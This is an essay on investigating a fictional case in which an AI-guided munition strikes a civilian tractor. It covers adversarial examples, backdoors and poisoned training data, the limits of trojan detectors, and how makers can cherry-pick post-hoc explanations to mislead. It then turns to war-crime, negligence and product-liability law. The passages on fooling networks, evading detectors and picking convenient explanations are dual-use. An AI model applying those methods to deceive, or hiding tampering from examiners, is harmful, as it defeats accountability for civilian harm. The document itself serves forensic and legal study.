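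Deception at the scene leaves physical evidence. The investigator can search the wreckage for a panel, look for it in earlier images of the same tractor, and ask the driver's neighbours when it appeared. The investigator can also rerun the network with the pattern covered in plain paint. If the score falls, the pattern mattered, not just the presence of a panel. In TrojAI's tests on images of traffic signs, even large background patches had no effect if they were plain black or random noise, but patches with specially designed content often did.

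Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that investigators should treat the results of training-data attribution as indicators, because in large models they are sensitive to the method's assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. Retraining the network without the suspect photographs is a stronger test, if the maker is willing.

### The tractor case completed

In the completed version of the invented case, the approved threshold was 0.95 and the log shows that an officer changed it to 0.85 without authority. The hash that the munition sent at launch matches the one in the maker's test report. The investigator then collects 200 images of tractors in ploughed fields and 200 of tractors elsewhere, all taken from the munition's height and camera angle. (The invented rates of 12 and 3 per cent used earlier came from a more mixed set of photographs.)

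The score for "gun" exceeds 0.85 in 62 of the images with ploughed fields, but in only 4 of the others. That gives a $z$ of 7.8. Reese and colleagues trust the formula only when each set has at least five errors, and one set here has four, so the investigator should use an exact test instead. It leads to the same conclusion, because a gap this large would occur less than once in a trillion tests if the ground made no difference.

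At the approved threshold of 0.95, the network would have mistaken only 3 of the 200 tractors in ploughed fields for guns. The officer's change therefore accounts for 59 of the 62 errors, or 95 per cent. If these tractors would have had the same error rate as tractors elsewhere without the ploughed soil, the soil accounts for 58, or 94 per cent. Most of the errors needed both the soil and the lower threshold, so the two percentages add up to far more than 100 and can't be treated as shares of the blame.

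The destroyed tractor is a similar case. It would have been spared if the officer had kept the approved threshold or if it had been on a tarmac road, so the officer's change and the network's dependence on ploughed earth were both but-for causes of the driver's death. The earlier calculation, which put the probability of a defect at 9 per cent once the log was known, was misleading because it assumed that there could be only one cause.

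The maker could object that a network that misidentifies 3 of 200 tractors at its approved setting is not defective. With so few errors, the true error rate could be from about 0.3 to 4 per cent, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the army asked for and how many tractors the munition would fly over. But the network already depended on soil before anyone used the weapon, and a test with a few hundred photographs of tractors on ploughed land would have revealed this.

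The defect may have led to the misuse. The officer lowered the threshold because the munition was failing to target real guns. If the network relied on ploughed earth to recognise guns, it would have given low scores to guns on roads or among trees, and the officer would have been compensating for the maker's mistake. The investigator can check this by running the network on images of real guns on different ground. The officer still had no authority to make the change, but the maker's mistake would have helped cause it.

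Neither the last image nor the wreckage shows a panel, and painting over the tractor's roof in the image changes its score no more than the same edit does for other tractors. This makes deception at the scene unlikely, but it doesn't show whether someone planted photographs in the training data.

### Why a well-trained network can be easy to deceive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network that misclassifies such an input may have learned exactly what its training rewarded.

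They consider a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

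Some features meet the condition on the left but not the one on the right. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using them, because it doesn't account for what an opponent might do.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned each image to a randomly chosen class. They then gave each image that class as its label. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person, yet networks trained on them were 63.3 per cent accurate on normal test images, compared with 95.3 per cent for networks trained on the original set and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, all the images of a class received the same wrong label, so anything visible in them would teach a network the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The networks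 must have learned from patterns that people do not see, and those patterns were good evidence of what was in normal photographs.

If this is right, a network that classifies a tractor as a gun because of a printed panel may have no flaw that its competitors lack. Networks with different designs tend to learn similar features, so an alteration that fools one often fools another. The enemy could therefore have made the panel without stealing the network's weights, and an investigator can't rule out deception by showing that the army kept its network secret. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on these features, explanations of the networks' choices cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. For example, a faithful map of what influenced a deceived network might look like random speckle.

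Other researchers accept some of this account and dispute the rest. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability can have further causes, and cite adversarial examples that do not use such features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that the features are predictive and not the result of overfitting, but describes experiments in which people guessed the network's label for most adversarial images at rates well above chance. The patterns may therefore be less alien than they first appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours a different cause, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal numbers than it can keep separate. The disagreement could matter to an inquiry because, if vulnerability comes from useful features, removing it may make the network less accurate. If it comes from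 the way networks store features, a maker might be able to reduce it with less loss of accuracy.

### Detecting manipulated inputs and poisoned data

Researchers have built detectors for manipulated inputs, but in a 2017 paper Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten of them. This weakness matters more for a munition in flight than for an inquiry, because an enemy can't design a printed panel to evade a detector that an investigator chooses a year later. Even so, a detector that finds nothing would be poor evidence that the image had not been manipulated.

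The TrojAI programme looked for tampering in the network itself. A trojan, or backdoor, is a response that someone hides in a model and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. The programme's teams mainly either searched the weights for statistical anomalies, which is fast but less effective on large models, or worked backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger. Reese and colleagues say that reconstructing triggers was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

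Both approaches raised false alarms. In 9 of the 12 rounds that Reese and colleagues examined for this problem, at least half the teams wrongly judged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models to be poisoned. Some of these models may have had natural vulnerabilities, which are accidental weaknesses that work like a trigger, but the researchers did not establish this. The programme's engineers built their deliberate triggers to work almost every time, while patches that exploited accidental weaknesses generally succeeded less often.

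A false-alarm rate of that size matters a great deal when tampering is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 90 per cent of poisoned networks and 10 per cent of clean ones, and that one network in 20 is poisoned. The probability that a flagged network really is poisoned is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

An investigator who reported sabotage on the strength of the flag alone would be wrong about two times in three.

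Detectors can also miss tampering that works only some of the time. The four best detectors had perfectly separated poisoned from clean models in one set of language models. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely and at worst was no better than guessing. On an earlier set of models that answer questions about texts, performance typically fell only slightly. Theoretical results also show that some forms of tampering cannot be detected by any practical examination of the finished network.

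Tracing poisoned training data is now a research subject of its own. *UTrace* (2024) deals with models that several parties train together while keeping their data private, so no one can look through all the examples. Suppose the maker in the tractor case traces the network's dependence on soil to 300 photographs of guns on ploughed earth, retrains without them, and finds that the tractor's score drops to 0.50. The photographs were then responsible for the higher score, but an enemy may have planted them, or a contractor may have taken them all in one afternoon beside a farm. To find out which, the investigator needs the contractor's invoices and the records of who uploaded what.

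### When weakness to deception or misuse is itself a defect

Reese and colleagues give an example in which a flaw is almost indistinguishable from an attack. A network learns to recognise schools in aerial images partly by their football pitches, because few military bases in its training data have one. It will therefore tend to mistake a base that has a pitch for a school. A commander who learned of this could build a pitch to disguise the base. The network and the image would be the same whether the commander built the pitch to deceive satellites or to let the soldiers play football.

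In both situations the network had a flaw before anyone exploited it. If the enemy exploits a weakness that the maker should have expected, the strike can result from both deception and a design defect. Enemies will try to deceive a weapon, so its maker should expect tricks such as a printed panel. Makers have also had a published warning since at least 2019, when Ilyas and colleagues wrote that networks will remain vulnerable unless training explicitly discourages them from using fragile features.

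Misuse can overlap with a defect in the same way. A unit whose munition keeps failing to identify real guns will be tempted to lower the threshold. If the software lets any officer do so without a password, a warning or a second person's approval, the maker has left an obvious danger in the product.

However, if every exploitable weakness counted as a defect, every learned weapon would be defective, because no current network withstands every form of deception. The word would then no longer distinguish careful makers from careless ones. Ilyas and colleagues also note that training for robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy, and a maker might reasonably accept some risk of deception in exchange for fewer ordinary mistakes, such as misidentifying a tractor. An inquiry therefore has to ask which attacks the maker could have foreseen and what the maker would have had to give up to resist them.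 Legal systems have different tests for this.

### Is the obstacle opacity or missing records?

The tractor case partly supports the claim that nobody can recover a network's reasons for choosing a target. The investigator never learned how the network computed a score of 0.91 from furrows, and if the enemy had used patterns that people can't see, there might have been no reason that anyone could put into words. But the reruns showed that the attack depended on both the soil and the threshold, which is most of what the investigator wanted to learn from the network.

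The claim that nobody can assign fault without those reasons does worse. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, argues that a harmful action can be attributed to a person only through what caused the system to take it. That is reasonable, but the cause may be a line in a settings log or a panel on a roof. For most of the questions in the tractor case, even a network that people could read like a book would not supply the answer:

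| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Would a fully readable network answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone change the threshold without authority? | Settings log, approval document | No |
| Was this the network that the maker tested? | Hash sent at launch, test report | No |
| Would the munition have attacked on other ground? | Last image, weights, comparison images | Yes |
| Did the enemy put a pattern on the roof? | Wreckage, earlier images, witnesses | No |
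| Did someone plant the photographs of ploughed earth? | Training data, records of who supplied it | No |
| Does the network contain a hidden trigger? | Weights, training data, detectors | Yes |

Missing records can leave any of these questions unanswered. If the munition had sent no image before impact, the investigator could not have rerun the disputed case and would have had only general error rates. If nobody had recorded where the photographs came from, the investigator could not have told an enemy's plan from a contractor's carelessness, no matter how well anyone understood the network.

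The parties who need the evidence often don't have it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in AI incidents by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the system's memory at the moment of the event disappear first, and are usually lost unless someone had already set up logging. The weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer. In the researchers' invented example, a financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model traces this to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that used the assistant reaches a conclusion with medium confidence, and an outside regulator, who sees only the outputs, can't tell whether the cause was the model or what people fed into it. All three examine the same kind of model, so their conclusions differ because of their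 access to the evidence. The researchers have not yet tested their method on real investigations.

Some cases would stay undecided even with complete records. Suppose the settings were as approved, the hash matched, the error rates were low and the scene showed nothing unusual, yet the munition still attacked a tractor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this possibility as "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model works as intended and causes harm without any attack. The investigator could report it as the most likely finding, but could not rule out a hidden trigger that happened to resemble something in the field. Here the obstacle is the model's opacity, which makes it much harder to identify a skilled saboteur than a careless maker or a disobedient officer.

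## Can an explanation supplied by the maker or the military be trusted?

So far, the investigator in the invented tractor case has had the network's weights and run the tests. In many inquiries, investigators won't have the weights and will instead receive a finished explanation from the company that built the network or the army that used it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such an explanation is of very little use in a dispute, even if nobody has lied.

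Explanations can be given in cooperative or adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model or a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting the parties have opposing interests. The standard example is a bank that refuses a loan and has to explain why to the customer, who may use the explanation to challenge the decision.

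Before the strike, the maker and the army both wanted a munition that recognised guns, so a heat map showing that the network relied on ploughed earth would have helped them both. After the driver's death, the same map is evidence against the maker. An explanation that the maker's engineers produced for their own use before the strike therefore deserves more trust than one the maker commissioned afterwards.

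### How a provider can mislead without lying

An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and in a dispute the provider has little incentive to supply a true one. Bordt and colleagues accept that a long relationship can keep a provider honest, because a wrong explanation would damage trust later. A maker that hopes to sell the army more munitions has this reason to be honest with the army, but neither the maker nor the army has the same reason to be honest with the driver's family, who will ask only once.

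The next premise is that a complicated model has no unique true explanation. One reason is that an explanation method can refer only to the model's inputs. If smoking causes a disease but a diagnostic model receives only age and blood pressure, the explanation may name age. Another reason is that there is no mathematically unique way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs.

The provider usually chooses the explanation method and its parameters alone. It has also chosen the model, often from several that perform about equally well. Some methods need reference data, a set of examples to compare the input with, and the provider selects those too. Several options may be defensible at each step, so the provider can try many combinations and hand over the most convenient result. An examiner can't call that result false, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

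A calculation with invented numbers shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the maker tries four methods, each with five baselines and three sizes of patch, which makes 60 heat maps. If each map had a 5 per cent chance of hiding the background's influence, and the maps were independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one such map would be

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

Maps of the same photograph tend to resemble one another, so the real chance would probably be lower. But someone who receives a single map cannot tell whether it was the first the maker produced or the sixtieth.

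### How far the explanations differed

Bordt and colleagues tested each kind of choice on small, well-known datasets. One model used 12 facts about a person from the 1994 US census to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. They used LIME, two versions of Shapley values and a counterfactual method called DiCE to explain its prediction for one individual. One of the Shapley versions attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first.

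A single method can also produce many explanations to choose from. On a German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. A bank that wanted to avoid an argument about one of those facts could look for a counterfactual that didn't mention it.

In one experiment, a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted how patients' diabetes would progress with 71 and 74 per cent accuracy. The models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their Shapley attributions differed for a patient about whom they agreed. Whoever chooses between two such models therefore also chooses the explanation, perhaps without knowing it.

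They also trained a model that told malignant from benign breast tumours with 96 per cent accuracy, and then trained the same kind of model on random labels. The second model was right only 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance, but its Shapley attributions were hard to tell from those of the first. Testing it on a few dozen cases with known diagnoses would have revealed the problem.

In an artificial example with two groups of people, almost all the credit moved from one feature to another when the researchers changed the reference data for a person from everyone to that person's own group.

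These results are mostly charts for single individuals, so they don't show how often reasonable explanations conflict. The argument doesn't depend heavily on that frequency, because a provider needs only one convenient explanation for the case in dispute.

### From tables to photographs

All of these experiments used tables, in which each column has a meaning, such as age or income. A photograph has no such columns, so someone must also decide how to divide it into parts and what to put in place of a missing part. That probably gives the provider more freedom to shape the explanation.

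In the invented tractor case, the army would prefer the Shapley calculation that used black paint, which gave the background about half of the total. The maker would prefer the one that used patches of ordinary field, which gave the background 16 per cent. Each could also choose a true counterfactual that directs attention to the other. The maker could report that the munition would have spared the tractor at the approved threshold, and the army could report that it would have spared the tractor on a tarmac road.

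The random-label result applies less well here, because an examiner can reject any type of heat map that fails Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests can rule out unreasonable methods, but note that many plausible ones remain.

The maker also has less choice of which model to explain after a strike. If the munition transmitted a hash of its weights at launch, the maker can't substitute a more convenient network, because that network's weights wouldn't match the hash.

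### Querying the system directly

To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the explanation. For example, an examiner who suspects that a lending model discriminates can run it on applicants of their choosing and compare the decisions. Such tests may resemble explanation methods, but the examiner designs them, not the party under examination.

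In the tractor case, this would mean ignoring the maker's heat map and running the network on tractors in ploughed fields and elsewhere, as the investigator did.

They don't claim that queries can answer every legal question. An examiner who also had the source code and the training data could check whether the provider had implemented its explanation method properly, and could retrain the model with other settings. The examiner still couldn't show that the provider's explanation was the wrong one among several plausible ones, and might not have the staff to re-examine a system that a large team had built. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave any discretion to whoever deploys an opaque model has to forbid the model and require one that people can read. They know of no research on how readable models hold up in adversarial settings.

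### Fixed protocols, neutral experts and leads

One reply is that the army's contract with the maker could specify the explanation method, the baseline, the patch size and the number of runs. Neither side could then choose whichever explanation suited it after a strike. Bordt and colleagues concede that good default settings exist in some cases, such as for how quickly LIME discounts altered inputs as they get further from the original.

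A protocol of this kind would stop the parties from choosing a method after the event, but they would still have to choose between black paint and ordinary field, and agreeing on one would not make it correct. The maker and the army negotiate the contract, and both may be content with a method that rarely reveals defects. Developers can also build a model so that explanations of it are misleading.

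A court could instead appoint its own expert, as US federal judges may. This expert would have no motive to choose a map that favours one side, but the map would still be ambiguous. The expert could report the range of results, for example that the background's share was between 16 and 51 per cent depending on what replaced the missing parts, which would be more informative than either figure alone. The expert would still need access to the network.

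The most practical defence of supplied explanations is that investigators can use them as leads. If the army hands over a heatmap that highlights the soil, the investigator can test the network on different soils, and a misleading heatmap will only have wasted some time. This is compatible with what Bordt and colleagues recommend, because the investigator relies on the test to settle the question. But a maker is unlikely to supply an explanation that points to a defect nobody else has noticed, so an investigator who follows up only the supplied leads may never look for it.

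### When the network is secret

The problem is worse with weapons because the maker and the military, who have the most to lose, hold nearly all the evidence. A state can classify that evidence, and the maker can claim that its share is a trade secret.

Even the lowest level of access that Bordt and colleagues consider lets an examiner query the system. The driver's family would not be able to query it, so they couldn't check whether the explanation even came from the network and would have to take the army's word for it.

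The maker and the army may also share interests. Each would rather blame enemy deception or an unavoidable error than face a finding against itself, so a joint explanation of that kind would be weaker evidence than two independent ones. Secrecy does have some justification, however, because an enemy who learned that the network often mistook tractors on ploughed earth for guns could exploit the error to make the army waste munitions. A state could partly address this concern by letting an examiner with security clearance submit test images and give the detailed results only to a court or inquiry. The weights would never have to leave the army's computers, although the public would have to trust the examiner.

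### What lawyers ask for

Much of what lawyers want to know is less open to this kind of selection. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger's *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest* sets out what a court needs in civil claims over harm from autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It does not discuss weapons. In a claim against the producer, the court may need to know whether a sensor failed, whether the developers trained the system for the setting in which it operated, and how often the whole fleet malfunctions. In a claim against the user, it may need to know when the user was entitled to rely on the system and whether they could override it.

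Courts may also want what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, meaning evidence of what the maker told users and regulators before and during operation. In the tractor case, that would include any warning to the army about ploughed earth. Unlike the background's share of the score, the existence of such a warning doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. The maker could still withhold the warning, or quote a failure rate measured only on easy terrain.

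They also reject the defence "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know". They think a producer should have to explain how it dealt with the system's unpredictability. The producer could do that with test plans and results, without explaining any single output.

### How courts screen the evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts, and the expert has applied reliable methods reliably. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that the rule covers experts who use AI to reach their conclusions. An expert who testified that a heat map proved the soil had caused the tractor's score would have to defend the method. The formula behind a gradient map is easy to explain, but no one can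 give a general error rate for the conclusion drawn from it. Test runs on 400 photographs of tractors would be easier to defend, because they produce error rates that the other side can check.

The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In the tractor case, the maker might send a technician who printed the heat map but knows nothing about how the method works.

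Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability standards to such evidence. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. According to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already enough. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to propose it for now. Under the revised text, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system had reliably produced the evidence.

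The draft note to the revised rule addresses some of the problems that Bordt and colleagues raise. It tells judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opposing party has access to it, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown it to be reliable. That party could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate.

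The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee heard from experts in Boston on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the output of ordinary software. A heat map would be hard to classify because it comes from a fixed calculation on a learned network. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

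Existing rules may already let an opponent find out how many explanations the other side tried. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Shell in which a federal magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to disclose its expert's AI prompts, because an expert's method is open to examination. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case over a factory explosion, an expert for 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30 per cent at fault. Both cases concern chatbots, but if an expert for the maker produced 60 heat maps and showed the court one, the magistrate judge's reasoning would also cover the other 59.

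Ontario may go further. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, its training methods and their prompts. The final text was still pending in November 2026.

All these rules apply to evidence in court, but an army that investigates its own strike usually doesn't have to follow them. It could accept the maker's single heat map without asking about the rest.

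## Does the law need an explanation of the network to find fault?

In the completed version of the invented tractor case, the network relied on ploughed earth and an officer lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 without authority. The driver would have survived if either of these things had not happened. Whether anyone is legally responsible depends on who is accused and of what. A war crimes prosecutor has to prove a person's state of mind, while a family suing a manufacturer over a defective product may not have to prove that anyone was careless.

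### War crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent, so a soldier who attacks a tractor because he honestly mistakes it for a gun has not committed this crime.

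Salmanowitz notes that, under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the laws of war bind persons and not weapons. A network has no intent, so the prosecutor must prove what a person intended. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and van Engers, 2021) gives the example of *United States v. Coscia*, in which the defendant used a high-speed trading program to manipulate the market with false orders. The American court found intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this.

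The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee doubts that the court could have convicted him without that testimony. Suppose he had asked only for maximum profit, and the program had learned by itself that false orders were profitable. An explanation of the program might show why it placed the orders, but not that anyone had wanted it to.

The officer in the tractor case is in a similar position. What matters is what the officer knew before the strike, and an earlier report of the network's error rates could prove that as well as an explanation could. In the investigator's tests, 31 per cent of tractors in ploughed fields scored above 0.85. If the munition passes over $n$ such tractors before it finds a gun, and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is

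$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^n$$

For ten tractors, the chance of at least one error is 98 per cent, compared with 14 per cent at the approved threshold, where the error rate was 1.5 per cent. An officer who had seen the higher figure, and knew that farmers were out ploughing, could hardly deny knowing what would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence could still argue that someone who was looking for guns had not directed an attack against civilians.

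More probably, the officer knew of a risk, not a near-certainty, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that a person can attack civilians "wilfully" through recklessness. ICC judges accepted a related standard in 2007, which requires that a person knew of a risk and accepted it, but other ICC judges rejected that standard in 2009. If recklessness is enough, the case against the officer is much stronger and doesn't depend on explaining the network, because anyone trained to use the munition would know that a lower threshold produces more false targets.

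Critics of autonomous weapons warn of an accountability gap, in which a weapon's autonomy leaves nobody criminally responsible for what would otherwise be a war crime. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that such gaps already exist. A soldier who genuinely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and fires on it commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the gap when states use only human soldiers.

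Bo, who answered Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, agrees that the gap exists but doesn't think it is inevitable. She expects the law to move away from direct intent and towards knowledge, risk and failures of supervision. She also warns against blaming people just because they were closest to the event. After some aviation accidents, investigators and courts focused on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so nobody knows how judges will rule.

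Bo adds that a black box may make it impossible for a court to apply its tests of causation. A court could still connect the officer's change to the driver's death using only the score and the settings log. Her warning is stronger where neither the image nor the weights survive, but no explanation method would help there, because it would have nothing to analyze.

### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, and Bo reports that many people see command responsibility as a panacea for the accountability gap.

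But Article 28 makes a commander responsible only for crimes that subordinates commit, and a munition is not a subordinate. If the officer who lowered the threshold lacked the intent for a war crime, there is no crime for which the officer's colonel could be responsible under Article 28. To convict the colonel separately for deciding to send the munition over farmland, the prosecutor would have to prove the colonel's own intent.

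An explanation becomes more important after a second strike. Suppose the investigator reports to the colonel that the network relies on ploughed earth and that an officer has been lowering the threshold. The colonel does nothing, and a month later the munition kills another farmer. The report is direct evidence of what the colonel knew before the second death, though a report that gave only the error rates and the settings log would be nearly as strong evidence.

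### States

A state can be responsible without anyone having intended harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require only that conduct be attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A state could not avoid responsibility by proving that an officer acted without authority, because the 2001 articles also cover what its organs, including its armed forces, do against their instructions.

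Whether there was a breach depends on the obligation. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An army that did everything feasible to verify its target can therefore destroy a tractor without breaching Article 57, while one that did not can breach it even if the munition hits a real gun. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also excuses a state under the separate rule against attacking civilians.

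To apply Article 57 to the tractor, the investigator must find out what else the army could have done. It could have asked for tests on ploughed land, kept the munition away from farms during the ploughing season, or locked the threshold. The munition transmitted its last image before impact, so someone might also have been able to look at it and call off the attack. Finding this out doesn't require an explanation of how the network computed its score. The reruns do help, because they show that tests on ploughed land would have revealed the danger.

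States also have a duty to prevent violations from happening again, and Kwik and van Engers make a better case for explanations here. An army that doesn't know why its munition hit a tractor can't easily fix the problem, and other units may be using the same software. If it learns that ploughed earth caused the error, it can retrain the network or restrict where units use it. Even then, an explanation is not indispensable because, as Kwik and van Engers accept, a user who cannot correct the cause can withdraw the weapon.

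### Is an unexplainable error unforeseeable?

Negligence is the usual civil standard for harm through carelessness. A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a comparison. A defendant is careless for omitting a precaution if

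$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test on ploughed land would have cost the maker €50,000 and led it to repair the network. Without the repair, there was a 10 per cent chance of a death that a court would value at €2 million. The expected loss is €200,000, so the maker was careless to skip the test. None of these numbers depends on how the network turns furrows into a score.

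Kwik and van Engers argue that opacity undermines foreseeability. If nobody understands how the algorithm works internally, its users can claim that they did not and could not anticipate the result. The Asser Institute (2024), a research institute in The Hague, summarizes their 2023 chapter more simply, saying that when an unexplainable system goes wrong, the error could count as unforeseeable. If this were right, it would make negligence, criminal intent and causation harder to prove.

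However, people can often predict what they can't explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they could foresee its main effects throughout. The maker could have done the same with the network. If it had tested $n$ tractors on ploughed land and found no errors, it could have been 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below about

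$$\frac{3}{n}$$

That is 1 per cent of 300 tractors. In fact, such a test at a threshold of 0.85 would have produced about 90 errors, and the maker would have known roughly how many to expect without knowing why the network made them.

Courts don't usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact mechanism either. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys explored it, a lamp fell in, and the explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. A maker of target-recognition software can likewise foresee that it will sometimes mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, even if nobody could have guessed that furrows would be the reason.

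Kwik and van Engers come close to accepting this. They think a commander deciding whether to deploy a weapon needs a reasonable understanding of how it will behave in that situation, not an audit of the algorithm, and they cite the view that knowing how inputs relate to outputs would probably be enough. An explanation would add most in conditions the tests didn't cover. For example, someone who knew that the network relied on bare, broken soil could predict errors on a building site even if nobody had tested it there.

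An army's claim that nobody could have known what its weapon would do can also count against it, because it admits that the army used the weapon without knowing. Kwik and van Engers cite legal writers who consider a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Kwik and van Engers themselves conclude that a state arguably cannot use fully opaque AI and still comply with the laws of war. On that view, the fault lies in fielding the weapon, and what happened inside the network during the attack hardly matters.

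This reply is stronger against the army and the maker than against the officer. The army chose the weapon and the maker could test it, whereas a junior officer may have had good reason to trust an approval document that listed it as reliable. An officer who ignores the approved settings loses that excuse. Launching an unpredictable weapon is at most reckless, which is not enough for a crime that requires intent. The law also leaves room for real accidents. Kwik and van Engers accept that it does not demand perfect accuracy and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful.

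### Defective products

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. Many US courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 2, a product is defective in design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

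In the tractor case, the family's expert might train a second network on photographs of guns on roads, grass and snow as well as ploughed earth. Suppose that at 0.85 the new network mistakes 5 of the 200 tractors in ploughed fields for guns, compared with 62 for the original, and recognises as many real guns. The family would then have good evidence of a reasonable alternative design, even if nobody can explain how either network works. If the new network missed many more guns, the court would have to weigh that loss against the added safety.

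The expert might have got the idea of varying the ground from a heat map or concept test, but the proof comes from comparing the two networks. The expert would probably need the maker's training data, which an American court can order the maker to hand over. The family could also propose an alternative that leaves the network unchanged, such as software that requires a second officer to approve any change to the threshold.

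Section 3 of the Restatement covers cases in which nobody can identify the defect. A court may infer that a defect caused the harm if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. In one of the Restatement's examples, a new blender shatters while its owner is making a milkshake, and the owner does not have to find the flaw in the glass. The rule resembles an older negligence rule from an 1863 English case, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court let him claim without proving what the staff had done wrong.

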